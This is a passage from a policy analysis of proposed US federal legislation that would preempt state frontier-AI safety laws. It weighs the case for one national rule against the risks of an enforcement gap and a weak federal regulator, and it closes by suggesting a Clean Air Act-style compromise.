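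The reply is persuasive about Idaho but less so about hiring. The draft's definition of a model covered more than frontier models, and it treated anyone who fine-tunes a model as a developer. Suppose a small company trains a program to rank job applicants and sells it to employers. Under the June draft, a state probably couldn't require that company to test the program for racial bias before release. The state could still regulate the employers who use it, and rejected applicants could still sue under general civil rights laws. But ARI's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that the evidence of discrimination is often in records that only the developer has. Applicants would find it harder to win without the test results.

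The practical test from *National Meat* could also make the strictest state laws the most vulnerable to challenge. Suppose a state allows a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice in at most 1% of test conversations, and companies can meet that limit with filters. If the state lowers the limit to 0.1% and companies can meet it only by retraining the model, a company could argue that the law now regulates development. The law's validity would then depend on how well filters worked that year. The July bill reduces this problem because it mainly uses the type of risk to define what states may not regulate.

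### The case for one national rule

Frontier developers sell the same models in every state, so their supporters want them to follow one set of rules. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Even ARI (2025), which opposes broad preemption, accepted that it could in principle spare small companies high compliance costs and make the law clearer.

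In November 2025, CCIA estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would come from extra tax revenue due to faster AI adoption, an estimate that depends on the group's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law.

These figures are of little use for assessing frontier safety laws. Developers can already use largely the same framework in California, New York and Illinois. State laws differ more on chatbots, hiring and other ordinary uses, which the July bill would mostly not affect. The bill would therefore do little to reduce developers' current costs. Its main benefit to them would be to prevent the states' frontier laws from diverging later.

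A stronger argument for a single rule is that one large state can set policy for the whole country. Suppose federal law let Tern Labs release a model if no more than 0.5% of dangerous requests got through, but California set the limit at 0.1%. Tern would probably not build a less safe version for Ohio, so California's limit would in effect apply nationwide, although people in other states had no vote on it. If the limit was too strict, it would hurt them too. A federal floor, which states could exceed, doesn't solve this problem, so industry groups may see little advantage in one.

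Supporters also point out that the Commerce Department has far more experience than any state in writing complex technical rules, and Bullock wants it to start building expertise in AI before a crisis. This is a reason to have a federal law, but it doesn't require replacing state laws, because the department could build the same expertise while they remained in force.

The bills include preemption partly because Republican support depends on it. Bullock describes the June draft as a trade in which Obernolte accepted substantial safety rules and Trahan accepted broad preemption. When Trahan switched to a federal minimum that states could exceed, the revised bill appeared without a Republican sponsor.

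### What the public could lose

The clearest danger is a period with no enforceable rule. ARI points out that the July bill would displace state laws immediately, though the market for independent assessors could take years to develop. If the president signed the bill on July 1, 2027, California could probably no longer enforce its requirement to publish a framework, but developers would have until July 1, 2028, to meet the federal one. The June draft had a similar flaw. A developer could have waited a year for its first audit, and the audit requirement expired after three years, so the states would have given up three years of authority for as little as two years of audits.

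Congress could close the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins. If a federal deadline were missed, the state duty would stay in place. Developers would have to follow state law for longer, but they already comply with SB 53.

States have also corrected mistakes faster than Congress. Within ten months of SB 53's signing, Illinois adopted a tighter reporting deadline than California's and added a yearly audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states have tried a range of approaches and that the more modest ones, which have become law, could serve as a blueprint for Congress. A permanent bar on state laws would end such experiments as AI systems became more capable. Bullock worries most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, because a federal framework written in 2026 could stay in force long after it became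 inadequate.

The three-year limit in the June draft was a partial answer because it would have forced Congress to revisit the question. But if Congress then failed to agree, the federal audit requirement would have expired along with the bar on state laws. A better design would let the bar expire while the federal duties continued.

Barring state laws would do more harm if the federal regulator were weak. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, and a department led by a skeptic might write weak rules. Both the June draft and the July bill would let state attorneys general enforce the federal duties, which would provide a check if the Justice Department neglected them. But state officials could enforce only the standards that Congress and the Commerce Department had set. If federal law set only a minimum, a state could respond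 to a weak federal standard by passing a stronger one.

A compromise could follow the Clean Air Act's rules for new cars. California can set its own emissions standards with federal permission, and other states can adopt California's standards but not write different ones. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards. A similar rule for frontier AI would limit the number of different state laws and let one state go beyond the federal minimum, though it would give California even more influence over the rest of the country.
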